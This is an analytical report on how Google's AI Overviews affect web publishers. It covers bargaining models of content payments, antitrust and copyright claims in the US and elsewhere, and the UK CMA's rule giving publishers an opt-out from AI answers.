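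One ChatGPT session can include many questions, so the rate per question is probably lower still. But people also use ChatGPT to draft letters or write code, which may not require a website.

In the data, Google sent websites 187 times as many visits as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT has grown since then, and Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 report that its search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. At that volume and the referral rates above, ChatGPT would lead people to a website 3 to 4 percent as often as Google does. Its total visits could be nearer 16 percent of Google's, because the few ChatGPT sessions that led to a website appear to have led to several visits each. Both estimates are rough, since OpenAI counts only requests that trigger a web search. A publisher would also receive most of these visits whether or not it stayed in Google, so they would make up for the lost Google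 traffic only if Google's users followed the publisher to ChatGPT.

Publishers also have more potential buyers than they did a few years ago. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes a marketplace run by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, where publishers can charge AI crawlers for access, and a similar system from Amazon. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to how AI products use their content. Its first partners included the Associated Press, Condé Nast, Vox Media and the USA TODAY Company.

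These buyers do not necessarily improve a publisher's position against Google, because the publisher can sell the same article many times. If Microsoft paid 8 whether or not Google used the pages, the publisher would earn more, but Google's payment would still be 7.5. If Microsoft paid 8 only for content that was missing from Google's answers, the publisher would lose that 8 by accepting Google's deal, so Google's payment would rise to (20 − 5 + 8) ÷ 2 = 11.5. Publishers could hardly offer such exclusivity as long as keeping pages out of Google's answers meant losing search traffic.

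Outsiders have difficulty measuring how easily Google can replace a publisher. The CMA expects Google's index to contain substitutes for much of the content that publishers withhold, and expects Google to make deals with key publishers whose content it needs. It gave these as reasons why opt-outs would do little harm to users. If the CMA is right, most publishers also have little leverage when they act alone.

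Liu's data show how quickly Google can change its sources. Before August 31, Amazon was a source in 60 percent of the AI Overviews for which it ranked in the top ten. For the same search terms, its share was 25 percent in the first week after that date and 37 percent by November. The shares for eBay and Home Depot fell by as much. Reddit fell from 51 to 43 percent but was back at 52 percent by November. Liu attributes the pattern to a change in how Google chose sources, because similar sites fell whether or not they blocked AI crawlers. Google could evidently write answers with much less material from some of the web's largest sites, although the data do not measure whether the answers were as good.

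Google's test of removing European news, which Paul Liu reported, also suggests that publishers are easy to replace. But the test measured use of Google and its revenue, not the quality of generated answers.

### When a threat to leave is credible

The formula assumes that a publisher's outside option always affects the price. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would really take it. In their experiment, this prediction performed well against the conventional method of splitting the gain.

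This matters because Google uses publishers' pages in its answers unless they opt out. A publisher that stays in the answers while asking for payment earns 65 and would earn only 60 if it left. The platform can ignore a threat to leave, because leaving would lose the publisher money. To get 7.5, the publisher has to withdraw and stay out until the platform agrees to pay.

Withdrawing costs the publisher 5 a month, and a deal would later bring in an extra 7.5 a month. A one-year deal would be worth 90, so the publisher could stay out of the answers for up to 18 months without losing money overall. But it would have to be confident that the platform needed its pages. If their use is worth only 2 to the platform, the platform will make no offer, and the publisher will have given up its citations without getting anything in return.

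Most publishers cannot tell which situation they are in. In its consultation, the CMA noted that Google did not tell publishers how often their content appeared in AI Overviews, and that Google's terms prohibited them from scraping to find out. The CMA's final rules require Google to report how users engage with a publisher's content in AI features. This will help publishers estimate the 5 they earn from citations, but not the 20 the platform earns from using their pages.

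### Ten publishers acting together

Now suppose there are ten such publishers, and the platform can write an answer only if at least one takes part. If all ten refuse, no AI Overview appears and each earns 100 from ordinary search, or 1,000 in all. If all ten take part, each earns 65, or 650 in all, plus any payment. Each publisher's income from ordinary listings falls from 100 to 60, in line with the loss of about 40 percent of clicks in the randomised experiments.

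Taking part costs the ten publishers 350 in total, so they will not accept less. If the overview is worth 500 to the platform, a deal produces a gain of 150. Each side gets 75, and the payment is 350 + 75 = 425, or 42.5 per publisher. If the overview is worth less than 350 to the platform, no payment suits both sides and the overview disappears. This could be bad for users who find the overview helpful, because the calculation includes only what the platform and the publishers earn.

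The group's threat to leave is credible, since 1,000 is more than 650. But its payment may depend on whether it withdraws its pages before the talks. If the ten publishers kept supplying pages during the talks, then by the reasoning of Binmore and colleagues (1989), the platform would have to pay them only 350, just enough to stop them leaving.

The result is very different if the ten publishers negotiate separately. If the other nine take part, the tenth earns 65 by joining them and 60 by refusing. If the other nine refuse and the tenth takes part, the overview still appears, with the tenth as its only source. The tenth then earns 60 from its listing and could receive all 50 of the citation income, for a total of 110, compared with 100 if it also refused. Each publisher is therefore better off taking part whatever the others do, so all ten take part and earn 65 each instead of 100.

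Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) found a connection to the same dilemma in a model where a platform shares its AI revenue with creators who let it use their work.

The problem is easier to solve if the platform needs several sources. Suppose it needs five of the ten, and six publishers refuse. No overview appears, so all ten earn 100. If one of the six went back, the overview would return, and that publisher would earn 60 plus a fifth of the citation income, for a total of 70. It therefore has no reason to go back. The publishers would then only have to be sure that enough others would refuse. AI Overviews cite a median of eight sources, but Google may not need that many.

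A group that includes only some of the publishers gets much less, because most of the leverage comes from the last few to join. Suppose instead that five publishers refuse and the platform can write an answer from the other five that is worth only 50 less. The five give up 25 in citation income by refusing, so the payment is (50 − 25) ÷ 2 = 12.5, or 2.5 each, compared with 42.5 each when all ten act together.

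*When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a theoretical model of how AI answers affect the supply of web pages, concludes that a single publisher's threat to opt out is weak because it adds so little to the pages available. A body representing many small publishers could lower the quality of the answers by withdrawing all their pages together. It is unclear how many real publishers would have to join, and for common facts the number could be very large. Publishers may also hesitate to organise for fear of breaking antitrust law, as *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) points out, although a collective bargaining law could remove that risk.

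### How leverage differs among publishers

Even the well-known publishers that win most AI licences negotiate with little information. Brookings notes that because disclosure is limited, publishers cannot see how often AI companies use their content or what it earns. It also reports that publishers with AI licences at first received many more clicks from AI products than other publishers. By the end of 2025 this advantage had almost disappeared, as click rates from AI systems fell about sixfold.

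Fewer clicks hurt publishers but strengthen their case for payment. If citations were worth 1 instead of 5 to the publisher in the example, the payment would rise from 7.5 to 9.5. Brookings argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they use, because AI systems need a continuing supply of good material. That is true of publishers as a group, but the example suggests it is not true of most individual publishers.

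Liu cites trade press reports from September 2026 that Google has invited around 100 publishers into a scheme that pays them for what they add to its AI answers. The names are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether these are the publishers Google would find hardest to replace. If they are, the payments would make collective action harder, because the publishers whose absence would hurt Google most would have less reason to join.

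National news is usually easy to replace because many outlets report the same event within minutes. An exclusive investigation gives a newspaper more leverage until other outlets summarise it. Subscribers and direct visitors also make it easier for a national newspaper to wait for a better offer. A local paper's reporting is harder to replace, but few people search for it, and advertisers may pay little to appear beside the results. The use may then be worth only 2 to the platform, and the formula still gives a payment of zero. The bargaining model therefore predicts low payments for some of the reporting that is hardest to replace.

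Reference sites are at a disadvantage in bargaining because they depend heavily on search and other sites often carry the same facts. Wikipedia has a further disadvantage because its free licence already lets others reuse its text. The CMA's rules also leave Google free to use open-source datasets, which may contain pages that a publisher has withheld.

However, reference sites do better from chatbots than most publishers do. Shi and colleagues found that reference and knowledge sites' share of ChatGPT's referrals was 13.1 percentage points larger than their share of Google's. The share was also larger for academic sites, by 5.4 points, and for technical sites, by 4.7 points. It was 27.5 points smaller for sites that rely on advertising, which makes chatbots a poor alternative for many news publishers. Even reference sites are getting a larger share of a much smaller total, because ChatGPT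 refers far fewer visits than Google.

Forum discussions are harder to replace than facts, and Reddit has another advantage over newspapers because one company controls access to all its communities and can negotiate for them at once. An independent hobby forum may have equally good discussions, but Google would lose little without it. But if AI Overviews increase activity on Reddit, as Zhang and colleagues found, Reddit gains more from citations, and the formula gives it a lower payment for the use of its content in answers.

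### Whether low payment means low value

Google's defenders can argue that publishers already get a good deal. In its 2019 post, Google said that snippets encourage readers to click through to publishers' sites and that licensing every news publisher was unrealistic. It also warned that letting payment decide which headlines appear would worsen results for users and smaller publishers. On this view, unpaid publishers still get free visibility. In the example, the publisher gains 65 from appearing in search and in the answers, while the platform gains 30. If the platform can easily replace the publisher, one would also expect a price of zero in a competitive market.

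The disagreement is largely about whether a free listing in ordinary search counts as payment for the AI use. If it does, the publisher already gets more than two-thirds of the joint gain. If it does not, only the gains from the AI use count, which are 20 for the platform and 5 for the publisher. Leaving the listing out is the better way to price the AI use, because Google listed publishers for free long before it had AI answers and can still list those that opt out. The choice doesn't matter for a publisher whose pages are worth only 2, because its payment is zero either way.

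The fact that few sites used the opt-out in its first weeks does not settle the question. In the example, the publisher prefers 65 to 60 and stays in the answers, whether its pages are worth 20 to the platform or 2. Other evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Payments after August 2026.** If the search penalty kept payments low, publishers that are hard to replace should now be able to negotiate money, even if none of them leaves. If easy replacement was the cause, payments should stay near zero for most. Google may again pay partly to head off regulation, since the CMA has said it could bring forward further measures on fair payment. An analyst should therefore check whether the money goes to the publishers with the most distinctive content.
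- **Prices that rivals pay for grounding.** A rival that sends publishers fewer visits should pay somewhat more. If the use is worth 20 to the rival but its citations bring the publisher only 1, the payment is 9.5, compared with 7.5 from Google. A gap of that size reflects the value of Google's visits. If rivals pay 9.5 and Google pays nothing for the same content, easy replacement is not a good explanation, unless Google's larger index gives it substitutes that the rivals lack.
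- **Answers without particular publishers.** Google could extend its removal test to AI answers, measuring errors, repeated searches and how often people come back. If the answers get worse only when many publishers are missing, each publisher is easy to replace but the group is valuable.
- **Clicks that citations bring.** A publisher could withhold a random half of its pages from AI answers and compare visits to the two halves, once Google offers control over individual pages. The CMA requires this by March 2027.

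## Choosing a legal basis for intervention

A publisher with weak bargaining power has a legal claim against Google only if Google has broken a rule. A regulator can also act if it has the power to write a new rule. Under American antitrust law, courts mainly consider whether a firm has harmed competition. European competition law also forbids a dominant firm to exploit its customers or suppliers, even if no competitor suffers. This difference matters in practice. In 2026 publishers lost two American antitrust rulings on Google's use of their content, while authorities outside the United States took up similar complaints.

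### What each claim has to prove

| Claim | What the firm does | What the claimant or authority must show | Main problem for publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying | Sells one product only to buyers who also take another | Two separate products, a forced purchase, power over the first product, and substantial trade in the second | Publishers don't buy AI Overviews, which may also be part of Search |
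| Reciprocal dealing | Sells only to customers who supply it with something in return | An agreement on those terms, market power, and harm to competition | Few publishers have an agreement with Google |
| Monopsony | Uses its power as a buyer to exclude rival buyers | Buying power in a defined market, and conduct that excludes rivals | Google pays nothing for most pages, so a court may see no purchase |
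| Self-preferencing | Places its own services above competitors' | Dominance, better treatment of its own service, and likely harm to competition | A court may treat an AI Overview as a search feature, not a rival service |
| Unfair prices or terms | Imposes terms out of proportion to what it gives | Dominance, and a comparison that shows the unfairness | Nobody agrees on the fair price |
| Regulation in advance | Has not yet broken any rule | That the firm meets the test for designation, and that the rule serves the law's aims | A legislature has to pass the law first |
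| Copyright | Copies protected work without permission | Ownership, copying of protected expression, and no exception that allows it | Anyone may reuse facts |

The main American rules come from the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so a violation needs at least two parties. Section 2 bans monopolisation, which one firm can commit alone. JOLT Digest, a companion to Harvard's law and technology journal, derives the four elements of tying in the table from past cases. It adds that the tying claims failed in the Microsoft and Epic cases, although the same conduct was illegal monopolisation.

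Google Search involves two possible ties, one affecting users and one affecting publishers. People who use Search get AI Overviews whether or not they want them. Publishers that wanted to appear in Search also had to supply their pages for AI answers, at least until August 2026. JOLT Digest argues that the user tie meets all four elements of tying. Even if it does, the natural claimants are rival answer engines, which lose users because of it.

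A complaint about self-preferencing has a stronger legal basis in Europe than in the United States. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above competing ones, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. American law has no general ban on favouring one's own products. In either place, a publisher would have to show that an AI Overview competes with its site. That is easier for a site that explains tax rules than for a newspaper with exclusive reporting.

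### Singh and Scott Morton's case under US law

Singh and Scott Morton base their case on Section 2. They accept that Google could lawfully index publishers' pages in return for traffic, but argue that the violation began when Google added AI uses to that exchange.

Singh and Scott Morton begin with Google's power as a buyer, which they derive from Judge Mehta's 2024 finding that Google has a search monopoly. A search engine needs web pages to build its index, so the firm that dominates search also dominates demand for those pages.

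Singh and Scott Morton argue that Google abused this power by indexing publishers' pages only if it could also use them for AI, and by taking pages for training and grounding without consent or extra payment. Their best evidence of coercion is a Reuters Institute study from February 2024, which found that 79 percent of the top US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, while 36 percent blocked Google-Extended, the control for Google's AI training. They attribute the gap to fear of losing visibility in search, although Google had promised that the control would not affect it. The study gave that fear as only one possible explanation. Others were that ChatGPT was better known than Google's chatbot, or that OpenAI had released its crawler first.

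A witness in the government's search case testified that Google used pages for AI Overviews even when publishers had blocked Google-Extended, because Google treated the control as covering its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and not its search division. Internal documents from the case listed several choices that Google could have offered publishers, including refusing AI training while staying fully indexed, and allowing training while keeping their content out of AI Overviews. Google offered none of these, and one document recommended that it "silently update" its policy with "no public announcement".

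Singh and Scott Morton draw too strong a conclusion from one of the documents. According to it, honouring opt-outs would have removed about 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a training collection. They conclude that half of publishers had opted out. But a few large publishers can account for much of the text, and their own figure for leading news sites is 36 percent. The document is better evidence of how much training text Google would have lost by honouring the opt-outs.

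The last step is to show harm. Publishers lose visits and the chance to sell licences. Singh and Scott Morton consider a licence for grounding more valuable in the long run than one for training, because training uses a page once while grounding uses it repeatedly for fresh information. A publisher could count those uses and charge for each. If Google uses the pages for free, publishers lose that income from their largest potential customer.

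Lost income alone does not establish a Section 2 violation, so publishers must also show harm to competition. They argue that Google gets pages on better terms than smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant can, which makes it harder for those engines to compete with Google. They say this harms users by weakening competition in search and leaving fewer original sources. The claim about rivals is legally stronger than the claim about sources, since few studies have measured whether publishers produce less when AI Overviews reduce their traffic.

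### The efficiency defence

A firm accused under Section 2 can defend its conduct as a way to make a better or cheaper product. Google would argue, as described earlier, that a single index and a single condition spare it from negotiating with millions of sites. The claimant can reply that the firm could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

The reply is strong here because an opt-out requires no negotiation. The publisher changes a setting and Google's software reads it, as it already does with the "noindex" tag. Google's internal list of options included such a control, and Google made one available to sites worldwide in August 2026, after the CMA's order. That timing suggests the obstacle was mainly commercial. Google could still argue that it needed time to separate the two uses. Its engineers' estimates from 2024 would be the best evidence of how much time it needed.

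The defence is stronger against a duty to ask permission first or to pay every site. Millions of small sites might never reply to a request, even if their owners had no objection, and their pages would then be left out of the answers. Negotiating a price with each site would cost more than most of the pages are worth.

Google's lawyers also called AI Overviews a "product improvement" at a hearing before Judge Mehta, according to Search Engine Journal. Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which hid AI Overviews, found no benefit from them that users reported, which weakens this argument. However, American judges are generally reluctant to second-guess product design, and a survey of general impressions is unlikely to overcome that reluctance.

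### The small publishers' case

Judge Mehta has considered parts of this argument twice. In 2023 Helena World Chronicle, which runs two news sites from Arkansas, and Emmerich Newspapers, which runs 22 from Mississippi, sued Google on behalf of American online news publishers. Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers’ ‘Monopoly Broth’ Antitrust Claims* (2026) reports that Mehta dismissed the case on March 20, 2026. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so Mehta did not weigh evidence on lost traffic.

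The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* gives Mehta's reasons, the first of which is antitrust standing. A private claimant must have suffered its loss in the market where competition has weakened. The publishers complained about competition in general search, but they had lost profits and licence fees as news publishers. Mehta treated them as suppliers to a monopolised market, and suppliers' losses are usually too indirect to give them standing.

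Mehta noted an exception for suppliers harmed by a buyers' cartel, which lowers the price in the market where they sell. A monopsony claim could use the same reasoning if the publisher defined the market as the one in which search engines acquire web pages. Singh and Scott Morton take roughly this approach. But Mehta also wrote that Google generally gives publishers neither money nor traffic in exchange for crawling. Publishers make their pages available in the hope that users will click. A monopsony claimant would first have to persuade a court that Google is buying the pages under this arrangement.

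The publishers also tried to show that Google monopolised online news, but their figures did not support the claim. They gave Google a 66 percent share by counting all 767.8 billion visits to Google and YouTube over a year as visits to a news site. The judge called the inference "utterly fanciful", since the count included people watching old music videos. The count also left out the news organisations' own apps. The publishers had themselves described online news as relatively easy to enter, which makes a monopoly less likely whatever Google's share.

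Their tying claim changed during the case, and Mehta rejected every version:

- **Search traffic tied to news content.** On this version Google would be buying the news content, whereas a tie forces the customer to buy a second product. Mehta saw one exchange, traffic for content, which courts have tended to treat as hard bargaining.
- **Search tied to AI Overviews.** He held that these are one product, because it is hard to imagine demand for one type of Google's results apart from demand for Google Search. Otherwise every box on the page could be a separate product.
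- **Search tied to Gemini.** He accepted that the chatbot may be a separate product, but the publishers did not buy it or receive traffic from it.

In a footnote he doubted that the arrangement hurt Google's rivals, since Bing and DuckDuckGo can collect the same news content as Google. His doubt challenges the central claim of Singh and Scott Morton's theory. The Reuters Institute figures are a partial answer to it, because many publishers refused to let OpenAI collect content that they let Google collect, but the figures don't cover Bing. To show harm, a claimant would need to compare what Google and its competitors can use, what each pays, and how much worse the competitors' answers are as a result.

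The publishers also challenged Google's purchases of Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and DeepMind in 2014. Claims for damages over an acquisition normally expire after four years, and Mehta held that later AI products had not restarted that period. Publishers could instead challenge the more recent launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, though the time limit for that claim is already running.

### The Chegg and Penske ruling

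Chegg, an online education company, sued Google in February 2025. According to Godoy, a Reuters reporter, it was believed to be the first single company to bring an antitrust case against Google over AI Overviews. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Billboard and Variety, followed in September. Columbia Journalism Review describes Penske's use of antitrust law as a new approach after two copyright rulings went against authors that June.

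Chegg and Penske Media both relied on reciprocal dealing, which avoids one weakness of the small publishers' case. The doctrine covers a customer who has to supply something to the seller, so the two companies had to show a deal but did not need to show that they had bought AI Overviews. Penske developed the theory in its *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in February.

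PYMNTS's *Google Asks Judge to Reject Media Company Claims Over AI Search Overviews* (2026) covers a January filing in which Google argued that AI Overviews are part of Search, that sites can block indexing, and that it guarantees nobody traffic. Google had also argued that the "Online Publishing" market, which Penske Media accused it of trying to monopolise, was implausibly broad, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025). At the hearing, Google's lawyers called the exchange of content for traffic a "vague historical course of dealing". Jason Kint, who heads a trade association of digital publishers, attended and thought that Judge Mehta was unreceptive to Google's account.

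Mehta nevertheless dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026. *Penske Media Lawsuit Over Google's AI Search Summaries Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) quotes his finding that the companies had described only an expectation of traffic in return for free content, and that "an expectation is not an agreement". *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026), on the trade site Media Innovation, reports that the tying claim failed because the companies had not shown separate products, and that the attempted monopolisation claim failed because they had defined the market too vaguely. Mehta did not hear the claims under state law.

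The lack of an agreement weakens Section 1 claims most. Section 2 does not require an agreement, so a better-defined monopolisation claim could survive without one, but it would still have to establish a market, power in that market and conduct that excludes rivals. An awkward consequence of the ruling is that a firm strong enough to collect pages without asking has fewer agreements to challenge than a weaker firm that has to sign contracts.

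Google is now signing agreements with the hundred or so publishers it pays for contributing to AI answers. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) repeats a report by The Verge that this pilot covers AI Mode and Gemini as well as AI Overviews. A publisher in the pilot would find it easier to prove an agreement but harder to claim that Google pays nothing.

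A claimant might have a better argument that AI Mode is a separate product than that AI Overviews are. AI Mode is closer to the chatbot that Mehta thought could be separate. Many participants whom Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode removed the extension or restored the list of links, which suggests that people want AI Mode and links for different purposes. Google's redesign of May 2026 weakens the argument, because it lets users move from an AI Overview into AI Mode and so makes the two look like one product.

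Google's new opt-out setting also changes what a lawsuit could achieve. Publishers can now refuse grounding and stay in Search, so a court order requiring Google to allow this would add little. A claim for damages would cover May 2024 to August 2026. American antitrust law triples proven damages, so publishers have a reason to sue again with a narrower market definition and better evidence.

After the ruling, publishers can still turn to state courts, copyright law and foreign regulators. A comment in The Information, relayed by Rao (2026) in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, that they have few options beyond licensing deals with Google therefore goes too far. The state route looks narrow, however. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a New York judge rejected a publisher's unjust-enrichment claim against OpenAI because federal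 copyright law overrides it. Other judges may reject a similar claim against Google for the same reason.

Other trial judges do not have to follow Mehta, but an appeals court could settle the question for the District of Columbia. An appeal in either publisher case would go to the court that is handling the government's search case. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as December 9. If the court overturned the finding that Google monopolised search, publishers would have to prove Google's power themselves.

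Mehta wrote that the court was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that Congress or regulators may be better placed to help them. He did not decide whether Google's terms are fair, because fairness is not the test under US antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that a firm does not break the law merely by having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices.

### Where exploitation is enough

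Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position. Its first example of abuse is imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". The Commission can therefore find a purchase price unfairly low without identifying a separate tied product. Singh and Scott Morton argue that using publishers' pages for AI without further payment could count as an unfair price or condition.

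Unfair prices and unfair conditions are separate claims with different tests. For prices, the EU courts' main guide is *United Brands* (1978), under which they ask whether a price bears a reasonable relation to the product's economic value, often by comparing it with other prices. For conditions, the authority asks whether a term is necessary for the purpose of the deal and proportionate to it. Google needs to copy a page to list it, but the new setting shows that it can list a page without using it in a generated answer.

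The Commission opened case AT.40983 in December 2025 to examine both kinds of harm. It is investigating whether Google used publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting publishers refuse while keeping their access to Search. It is also examining YouTube, where creators have to let Google use their videos for AI training while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from doing so. The YouTube part concerns competition among AI companies and resembles the harm that must be shown under American law. Singh and Scott Morton similarly complain that creators can refuse AI training by other companies but not by Google.

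The Commission was still gathering evidence in September 2026, when it questioned publishers. French press groups complained to it in October. Neither step means that the Commission has found a breach. For the future, Google's new setting weakens the complaint about refusal, but it does not settle the questions of payment and past conduct. Cohen and Davies's academic article on AI Overviews also traces the competition concerns to publishers' inability to opt out. Davies was a software engineer at Google until 2022.

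The French competition authority has also received a request to act. In March 2024 it fined Google €250 million for breaking promises made in an earlier case about payments to the press. One finding was that Google had trained Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, on publishers' content without telling them. Until Google-Extended launched, publishers could not refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared on other Google services. The complaint about AI Overviews is similar, but in 2024 the authority was enforcing specific promises, so it did not have to prove a new abuse.

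Turkey's competition authority issued an interim order on October 8, 2026. Under Turkish law, it can order temporary measures when serious and irreparable harm is likely before its final decision. These measures must preserve the situation before the suspected violation and cannot go further than the final decision could. They suit publishers that might run out of money during a long investigation. An interim order does not establish that Google broke the law, and the authority may reach a different view after a full inquiry.

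Japan's law fits the bargaining evidence more directly. It bans the abuse of a "superior bargaining position", which a firm can hold over one trading partner without dominating a whole market. The test is whether the partner's business could withstand ending the relationship. In 2023 Japan's Fair Trade Commission warned that very low payments for news could break this rule, and it has since turned to AI search. Competition inquiries can be slow. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened one into Google's display of news in 2019, before AI Overviews existed.

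Regulating in advance moves most of the proof to an earlier stage. Once the EU has designated a search engine under the Digital Markets Act, it does not have to prove dominance or harm for each breach. The Act bans self-preferencing in rankings and requires fair access conditions for businesses that use the search engine. In November 2025 the Commission opened a case under these provisions over how Google demotes some commercial content on news sites. Under Britain's firm-by-firm rules, the CMA could order Google to change its treatment of publishers without finding that it had broken the law. But publishers can use this route only where a legislature has created it, and they depend on the regulator's choice of rules.

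### What copyright adds

Copyright gives a publisher a claim against copying even when the copier has no market power. In the United States, the usual defence is fair use, and one of its four tests is whether the use harms the market for the original, for example by replacing it. Evidence that AI Overviews divert readers is relevant to that test, but an answer can replace a visit without infringing copyright. An answer that states the passport fee may replace a visit to the newspaper's guide, but nobody owns that fact. An answer that closely follows a restaurant review is easier to challenge. The Ziff Davis ruling also limits what publishers can do with robots.txt, because the judge held that the publisher had not shown that such instructions count as a technical protection measure under copyright law.

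Even a clear right to refuse raises the price a publisher can negotiate only if the publisher can withstand the loss of traffic from refusing. In 2019 France gave press publishers a right over extracts of their articles online. Google responded that it would show extracts only from publishers that allowed this free of charge, and most agreed because they feared losing traffic. In 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate payment in good faith. The dispute over payment has since spread to other platforms, including Meta, whose payments were the subject of a French ruling in July 2026.

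### Which facts matter under which law

The same evidence can decide a case in one legal system and count for little in another.

| Fact from the earlier steps | US antitrust law | Law on exploitation | Regulation in advance | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's share of search | Needed, but the publisher's harm must be in the right market | Shows dominance | Matters mainly at designation | Irrelevant |
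| Visits lost to AI Overviews | Show the loss, not the violation | Show what publishers give up | Help justify a rule | Matter where copied expression replaces the original |
| What Google gains from the pages | Matters little before damages | Central to a fair price | Central to a payment rule | Guides a licence fee |
| Cost of refusing the AI use | Shows coercion | Shows that Google imposed the terms | Central to an opt-out rule | Irrelevant to infringement |
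| Whether AI answers are a separate product | Decisive for tying | Useful but not essential | The rule can name the features it covers | Irrelevant |
| What rivals can use, and at what price | Central to harm to competition | Gives a price to compare | Helps set terms | Shows that a market for licences exists |

In the earlier bargaining example, the publisher got nothing, but it would have received 7.5 if it could have refused only the AI use. An American court would consider the missing 7.5 only after the publisher had proved harm to competition, and then as a measure of damages. In Europe, the same shortfall could itself be evidence of an unfair price.

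If other sites can easily replace the publisher, the payment is zero with or without the condition, and an unfair-price claim fails. The condition can still be unfair, because the publisher had to accept an AI use that was not needed to list its pages in search. Proving this does not require estimating what the pages are worth, so it is the easier case for an authority to bring on behalf of publishers that Google could replace.

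## Giving publishers a right to opt out

If the objection is to Google's condition rather than its price, the direct remedy is to remove the condition. Publishers can then stay in Search while refusing to supply content for AI answers, and nobody has to work out what their pages are worth. The CMA ordered Google to allow this on June 3, 2026, and Google made a setting for it available to websites worldwide on August 31. By mid-November, hardly any sites appeared to have used it.

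### Four controls and what each costs

The table adds the new setting to the three older controls and compares what each one costs.

| Control | What it keeps pages out of | Smallest part of a site it covers | Cost in ordinary Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Googlebot in robots.txt, or add "noindex" | Search, including its AI features | A page | The page leaves Search, or stays listed with no description |
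| Add "nosnippet", or "max-snippet" set to zero | AI features in Search | A page | The listing loses its text and attracts fewer clicks |
| Block Google-Extended in robots.txt | Training of Gemini models; grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers | Any part named in the file | None |
| Exclude the site in Search Console | AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | A directory (single pages due by March 2027) | None, according to Google |

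The snippet tags keep pages out of AI answers. Liu found three sites whose listings almost never show a snippet, and AI Overviews cited them on only 4 of 309 results, compared with 46 percent for sites that always show one. But a changed tag can be slow to take effect. Google warns in *AI features and your website* that it may take several days to several months to crawl a page again.

Google introduced Google-Extended in *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023), about eight months before AI Overviews became a default in the United States. Google-Extended still does not keep sites out of AI Overviews.

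The newest control is in Search Console, the tool owners use to manage their sites on Google. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, an owner can include a site, exclude it, or let one part inherit the choice made for the whole. Sites are included by default. A newspaper could exclude only its investigations directory by registering it as a separate "property". PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* says the control works only for whole domains, but Google's own examples include directories.

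Exclusion usually takes effect within one or two days. Google then stops linking to the site in its AI features and stops grounding answers in the site's pages, so the site receives no traffic from those features. Google says the setting is not a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Google may still use the pages to help its systems understand the language of queries and websites.

Opting out may also remove news publishers from some Top Stories boxes. Search Engine Journal reports that Google now places some of these boxes inside AI Overviews, and that the search analyst Shehata expects publishers that opt out to disappear from them. Google has not confirmed this. If Shehata is right, publishers that opt out would lose visibility in a feature that used to be part of ordinary results, and they would lose more as Google moved more of these boxes into AI Overviews.

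### What the CMA ordered

The CMA's power comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. A conduct requirement must serve one of the Act's three objectives and be one of the types the Act permits. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* relies on the objectives of fair dealing, and of trust and transparency. The main permitted type lets the CMA stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its generative AI alongside its search engine. This is close to the tying claim that failed in the American courts, but the CMA didn't have to prove that AI Overviews are a separate product.

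The CMA also had to show that the rule would be effective and proportionate. The rule's stated aim is to let publishers make "properly informed and meaningful decisions" about dealing with Google in search, so it also requires Google to report engagement and attribute sources. Raising traffic or payments is not part of the stated aim, although the CMA expects the rule to support both.

The controls must cover training and grounding, both in Search and in Google's other AI services, such as the Gemini assistant. The CMA's January proposal had left out training within Search. Publishers objected that Google could fine-tune its search models on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding, and so still use their content in its answers. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic and that excluding pages could make Google worse at judging their relevance. It later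 told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of fine-tuning for models used only to write AI answers.

The final rule therefore covers fine-tuning, but if a publisher opts out after Google has trained a model on its pages, Google does not have to remove those pages from the model.

Google also had to let publishers withhold individual pages and directories from grounding. It argued that page-level control would force it to crawl pages constantly and would give users a fragmented experience. The CMA found no evidence that Google would need to crawl more, and noted that Google already offers page-level controls for other purposes. The CMA expected more publishers to use an opt-out if they could apply it to part of a site, which would give Google a stronger reason to ensure publishers benefit from its AI features.

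Google may not get around an opt-out by acquiring the same content elsewhere, for example by paying another company to crawl the site. It also may not penalise publishers for opting out by lowering their rank or otherwise disadvantaging them in ordinary search. The CMA added the ban on penalties after its consultation because publishers might fear that Google would push them down the rankings in other countries.

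Any publisher can benefit, wherever it is based, but the duty applies only to answers that Google shows to people in the UK. Google went beyond this by opening its setting worldwide. The main dates are:

- **June 17, 2026:** Google began to honour exclusions for some UK site owners.
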